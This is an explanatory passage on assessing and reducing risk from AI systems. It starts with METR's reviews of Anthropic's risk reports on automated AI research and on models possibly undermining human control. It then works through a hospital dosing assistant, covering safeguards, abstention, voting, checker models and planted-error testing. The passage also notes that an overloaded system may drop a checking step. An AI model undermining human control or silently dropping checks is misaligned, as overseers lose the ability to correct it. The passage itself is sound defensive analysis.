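Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. A second review in November drew on much more non-public data and covered a different danger, that models speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026)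 had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk from automated research.

Because a catastrophe cannot be reversed, the earlier reasoning favours basing the decision on an upper bound for the risk rather than on the estimate, but nobody can currently supply a convincing bound. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a period of months. Requiring a strict bound would therefore stop the most capable models altogether, while a rule based on the estimate would let each developer proceed on its own judgement.

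Comparison with a baseline is less useful here than in the hospital, which can count the wrong doses its nurses would otherwise give. Withholding an advanced model also does harm, such as delaying medical research, but there is no record of past catastrophes to weigh against that harm. Developers could still state in advance what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate and how confident they must be that the true risk is lower. Reviewers could then dispute a specific figure instead of a vague phrase like "very unlikely".

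## Choosing safeguards and checking how much they reduce risk

If 96 harms a year are too many, the hospital has to add safeguards and estimate the risk again. Some safeguards fail far more often than others, so engineers try them in a set order.

### The order of preference

BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains the order in which medical device manufacturers choose safeguards. The manufacturer first tries to design the device so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. If that isn't possible, it adds protective measures such as barriers and alarms. If these do not reduce the risk enough, it gives users warnings, instructions and training. Article 9 of the EU AI Act follows the same order.

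Warnings are the last choice of safeguard because users do not always follow them, and US military rules limit how far a team can rely on them. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide to defence procurement, a team needs a waiver to use a written warning as the only safeguard against a hazard in the two most severe categories. A briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, states that no amount of training or warning justifies recording a hazard as eliminated.

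For the dose assistant, the best design change is to stop the language model from writing doses. The model still interprets the question and finds the drug in the formulary, but an ordinary program calculates the dose and displays it beside the formulary entry. This prevents the model from misplacing a decimal point in the answer, though it can still pick the wrong drug or misread the patient's weight.

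The hospital can also narrow the intended use. BSI mentions excluding vulnerable patient groups as an option when the remaining risk is too high. If the assistant gives dangerous answers to 5% of the 2,000 questions a year about newborns, excluding newborns prevents 100 dangerous answers a year. But neonatal nurses would then work out those doses themselves, and at an error rate of 2% they would make about 40 dangerous errors, so the net reduction is about 60 a year.

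### Safeguards for each kind of problem

| Problem | Safeguard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Varying answers | Ordinary programs that calculate and check every dose | The wrong drug or the wrong weight |
| Drift | A fixed version, staged release and rollback | Changes in the questions or in how staff use the assistant |
| Late harm | Short first prescriptions, follow-up tests and traceable records | Injury before the first test |
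| Confident errors | Refusals, and staff who commit to a dose before they see the answer | Errors that convince both the model and the nurse |

A program that checks doses needs limits based on the patient's weight. Suppose a newborn weighing 3 kg should get 45 mg of paracetamol. A tenfold overdose is 450 mg, which is less than an ordinary adult dose, so a program that checks only against the adult maximum would let it through. The program should take the weight from the patient's record, not from what the nurse typed.

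The hospital can limit drift by pinning the version, which means using one named version until it chooses to change. Pinning preserves that version's errors, and it does not stop the supplier from changing the software around the model. The hospital still needs its weekly checks, and it must move to a new version when the supplier withdraws the old one.

The hospital can move to the new version in stages. At first, the new version answers real questions without anyone on the wards seeing its answers, and pharmacists check a sample. This puts no patient at risk, but it does not show how staff will react to the answers. The hospital then releases the new version to wards that ask 10% of the questions, and the pharmacists check every answer there. If the update has doubled the rate of dangerous answers, they will probably detect it after about 660 answers, which takes less than two weeks. By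 then, the update has produced about 8 extra dangerous answers. If every ward had received it at once and the pharmacists had checked 100 answers a week, it would have produced about 300 extra dangerous answers before they detected the problem. The first wards have to include children's wards, or the trial will miss a fault that affects only children.

Rollback means returning to the earlier version. It works only if the supplier has kept that version available, it still runs with the current formulary, and someone on duty has the authority to order the switch. The hospital should rehearse a rollback before it needs one. Chishti and colleagues list other responses to a failed update, including changing the prompt and switching to a fallback system, followed by retesting.

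For harm that appears late, the hospital can make decisions easier to reverse. It could limit the first prescription of the kidney drug to 14 days and require a blood test before renewal, so that a wrong dose lasts two weeks instead of a year. If it stored the model version with every answer, it can also trace patients who may have been affected by a faulty version. This would be slow, because a fault that lasted 6.6 weeks would leave about 25,000 answers to search, so the pharmacists should start with the drugs on which that version failed their tests.

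For a clinical assistant, *RADE* recommends keeping the scope narrow, showing how old the evidence is, refusing often and referring to a clinician. It also warns that a system close to its computing limits may respond to heavy demand by switching off a checking step or searching less. The hospital would then lose an automated safeguard on its busiest nights, when nurses also have the least time to check the assistant's answers.

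### Refusing uncertain questions

In selective answering, the assistant answers only if its confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise refers the question to a pharmacist. Researchers call the share of questions answered the coverage. The table applies two cut-offs to the 1,000 answers from the calibration test, where any departure from the formulary counted as wrong:

| Confidence needed | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers given | Right answers withheld |
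|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 109 | 10.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 64 | 7.1% | 55 |
| 99% | 70% | 28 | 4.0% | 219 |

The stricter cut-off blocks 81 wrong answers but also 219 right ones. In tests on scientific and biomedical questions, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that refusing low-confidence questions often halved the error rate among those still answered.

The method fails if the model is poorly calibrated and the hospital takes its stated confidence at face value. With a cut-off of 98%, the hospital would expect at most 2% of the answers given to be wrong, but 4% would be. The hospital can instead choose the cut-off from checked results. However, no cut-off in this table brings the error rate below 4%, because the remaining 28 errors have the same stated confidence as the right answers.

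Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use checked results to guarantee a limit on the error rate. For each possible cut-off on the confidence score, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers given. They then choose the cut-off that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the bound below a target. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but they must rank wrong answers below right ones reasonably well. With 28 errors in 700 answers, the hospital's 95% upper bound is about 5.5%, so it could not guarantee a rate below 5%. If it compares several cut-offs, it needs a stricter confidence level for each, because one of them may meet the target by luck.

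Meeting a strict error target can mean withholding many answers. On a set of trivia questions, one model in Dong and Shinnou's tests gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time. To meet a 5% target, it could answer only 62% of the questions. A weaker model was wrong 16.3% of the time. In 34 of 100 trials, no cut-off met the target for this model, and in the other trials it answered an average of 24% of the questions. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a study of image questions in which keeping false claims below 5% meant withholding more than 80% of all claims.

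Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. The system gives a list of possible answers instead of just one, and the list is long enough to include the right answer with, say, 90% probability. The system first scores the right answers to a set of past questions and finds the cut-off that 90% of them would have passed. For a new question, it lists every answer that passes. If the system recommends doses, a list of four suggests more uncertainty than a list of one.

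The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that past and future questions behave like cards from one shuffled pack. It also holds only on average across all questions, so the lists could include the right answer 91% of the time for adults but 60% for newborns. Hospitals should also check what a guarantee covers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods limit only the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 2% and the system answers 10% of questions, up to one in five of its answers may be wrong.

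A silent update breaks the assumption even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, lists designed to include the right answer 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the models ran at the settings used to choose the cut-off. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. The effect varied between models and tasks, and some mismatches made the lists longer than necessary. A supplier can protect against changes between known settings by calculating a cut-off for each and using the most cautious one, but this does not protect against a setting that nobody tested.

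Developers can also train a model to refuse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods with a model trained only for accuracy and combined with an outside cut-off. At the same coverage (the share of questions answered), the model with the outside cut-off had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower. The cut-off also let the user adjust the coverage. In one of the models trained to refuse, coverage barely changed even when the researchers changed the reward for refusing. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier for a cut-off that it can set itself.

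### Voting and second opinions

If answers vary, the assistant could answer each question three times and give the majority answer. With a 1.2% chance of a dangerous answer on each run and independent errors, the chance that at least two of the three are dangerous is

3 × 0.012² × 0.988 + 0.012³ = 0.0004, or about 0.04%.

Dangerous answers would fall from 2,400 a year to about 86. But the hospital measured a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same question. The beta-binomial model allows for this by letting the failure chance q differ between questions according to a beta distribution. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the distribution's two parameters from the average failure rate p and the correlation ρ:

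α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.008

β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.659

The average of q² is then 0.00726 and the average of q³ is 0.00546. The chance of a dangerous majority is

3 × 0.00726 − 2 × 0.00546 = 0.0108, or about 1.1%.

Voting removes only about 230 of the 2,400 dangerous answers. The hospital's own test gives a similar error rate after voting, about 1.0%, because the vote would still be wrong every time on the three questions the system always got wrong and about 22% of the time on the ten it occasionally got wrong.

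The calculation assumes that wrong answers agree. If one run gives 1,800 mg and another 18 mg, neither has a majority. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers matched. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers matched 59% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right when the model reasons, although reasoning also left far fewer questions on which the model was usually wrong.

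The hospital would reduce risk more by referring every disagreement between the three runs to a pharmacist than by taking a vote. In the beta-binomial model, one or two of the runs give a dangerous dose on 1.4% of questions, which means about eight referrals a day. All three give a dangerous dose on 0.55% of questions, so fewer than half of the dangerous answers remain, about 1,090 a year. Harmless differences between runs would add more referrals.

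Some models give such consistent answers that extra runs don't help. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict people's votes, Claude gave the same prediction on all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Its errors were no lower with five runs than with one.

Different models also tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

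No method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so a team that relies on them will overestimate the benefit of adding models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated how far voting can reduce error when each agent is right 80% of the time. With the correlations measured between models from different families, 21% to 90% of a single agent's error would remain however many agents voted.

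The same problem affects a model that checks another model's answers. Suppose a checking model catches 90% of the errors the pharmacists invented but only 40% of the errors the assistant really makes, because both models tend to get the same things wrong. Based on the invented errors, the hospital would expect 240 dangerous answers a year to get past the checking model, but 1,440 would. Several models can also all approve a wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

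A model can also check its own answers, with mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had a small model answer only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident. Measuring confidence by the model's judgment of its own answers, rather than by the probability of their words, lowered the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% on science questions, but only from 44.4% to 39.5% on questions designed to attract popular misconceptions. An ordinary dose calculator is more likely to catch errors the model misses, because it was not trained on the same text.

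### Warnings, sources and answering first

A line under each answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes is the easiest safeguard to add, but among the weakest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice. In one, medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT, and showing some of them the standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its advice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Telling users where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. A specific warning such as "check the weight in questions about newborns" is therefore more promising than "check important information".

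A model can also reduce people's reliance on it by expressing uncertainty. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people followed a model's answers less when it expressed doubt in the first person. This helps only if the model expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warned that models at the time could not express uncertainty reliably.

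Showing sources is a better-supported safeguard than adding explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that listed sources. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. The hospital can make checking easier still by displaying the formulary entry itself, so that the nurse does not have to open a link.

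Cognitive forcing requires people to think before they see the advice. For example, the nurse enters her own dose first, then the assistant shows its answer and highlights any difference. Buçinca and colleagues tested such methods with people who made decisions about nutrition and received some wrong AI suggestions. The methods reduced over-reliance, but *Is That Clear?* notes that users rated them less favourably. Nurses who dislike the extra step may type any number to get past it, so the hospital should check whether their first answers are serious attempts.

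The extra step also takes time. At one minute per question, 200,000 questions a year add about 3,300 hours of work, or roughly two full-time nurses. Suppose the step reduces the share of dangerous answers that staff act on from 80% to 50%, which cuts harms from 96 to 60 a year. Suppose it also raises the share of right answers that nurses reject from 7% to 10%, or about 5,900 more rejections a year. If nurses work out those doses themselves, with a 3% error rate and a second nurse who catches half the errors, they cause about 4 additional harms. Overall, the step then prevents about 32 harms a year and takes about 100 hours of nursing time for each. Requiring it only for the most dangerous drugs would save much of that time and give nurses regular practice in calculating those doses.

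### Testing a safeguard before counting on it

Even experts can be poor safeguards against AI errors. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than the dose assistant's, and the setting was artificial, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that a qualified reviewer will catch most errors.

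The hospital can measure how many errors a safeguard catches by planting known ones. Airports do this with baggage screeners, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The pharmacists can test an automated check on hundreds of wrong answers without involving any patients. They should use errors the assistant has really made, and include unusual but correct doses to find out how often the check blocks a right answer.

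For a safeguard that depends on people, random assignment gives a fair comparison. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), researchers planted flaws in AI writing suggestions and randomly assigned 65 students to justify each decision in writing and another 65 only to accept or reject each suggestion. The hospital could similarly assign 100 nurses at random to enter a dose first and 100 to use the ordinary display, and show each nurse one planted error. If 50 nurses in the first group and 80 in the second accept the error, the safeguard reduces acceptance by 30 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 17 to 43.

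A simulation on a quiet afternoon may make the safeguard look more effective than it is, so the hospital also needs a test during ordinary shifts. Suppose nurses must press a button to accept a dose. To test them, the software occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one, records whether the nurse accepts it, and shows the correct dose before she can leave the screen. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. The hospital should test potentially lethal errors only in the simulation, because the correction might fail. Two planted errors a day would raise the share of dangerous answers on screen only from 1.2% to about 1.6%, so nurses would have little reason to be more alert than usual. If they accepted 130 of 200 planted errors, the error acceptance rate would be 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 72%.

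Safeguards also need testing in the order in which they operate, because each one receives only the errors that the earlier ones missed. Suppose the hospital moves the arithmetic to an ordinary program, refers disagreements between three runs to a pharmacist, and makes nurses enter a dose first. The table compares the estimates from separate tests with measurements of the whole sequence:

| Stage | Separate tests, multiplied | Measured in sequence |
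|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers a year at the start | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Left after the program removes 50% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Left after referring disagreements | 546 (removes 54%) | 960 (removes 20%) |
| Acted on by staff | 273 (accept 50%) | 624 (accept 65%) |
| Harms, at a 5% chance each | 14 | 31 |

The program has already removed many of the errors that varied between runs or looked odd to a nurse, so the later safeguards catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. An assessor who multiplied the separate results would understate the remaining harm by more than half.

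The extra rejections of right answers add about 4 harms, bringing the residual risk to about 35 harms a year. If a wrong dose harms 2% of patients instead of 5%, the residual risk is 14 a year, and if it harms 10%, the risk is about 70. If the original error rate is also at the top of its range, the risk is about 110, still above the limit of 100. The hospital now has a much lower estimate, but it cannot rule out exceeding its limit until it knows more about the assistant's error rate or the chance of harm.

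The hospital should repeat these tests too. If nurses got used to the extra step and acceptance rose from 65% to 80% within a year, wrong answers would cause 38 harms instead of 31.

Tenfold overdoses need a separate calculation. The earlier test showed, with 95% confidence, that the assistant would produce at most 200 a year. Suppose the pharmacists run 300 different tenfold overdoses through the program that checks doses against the patient's recorded weight, and it blocks them all. By the 3/n rule, the program misses at most 1% of such errors, so at most 2 overdoses a year would get through. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold. This estimate is valid only if the 300 cases resemble the overdoses the assistant would produce, including those caused by a wrong weight in the patient's record, which this program cannot detect.
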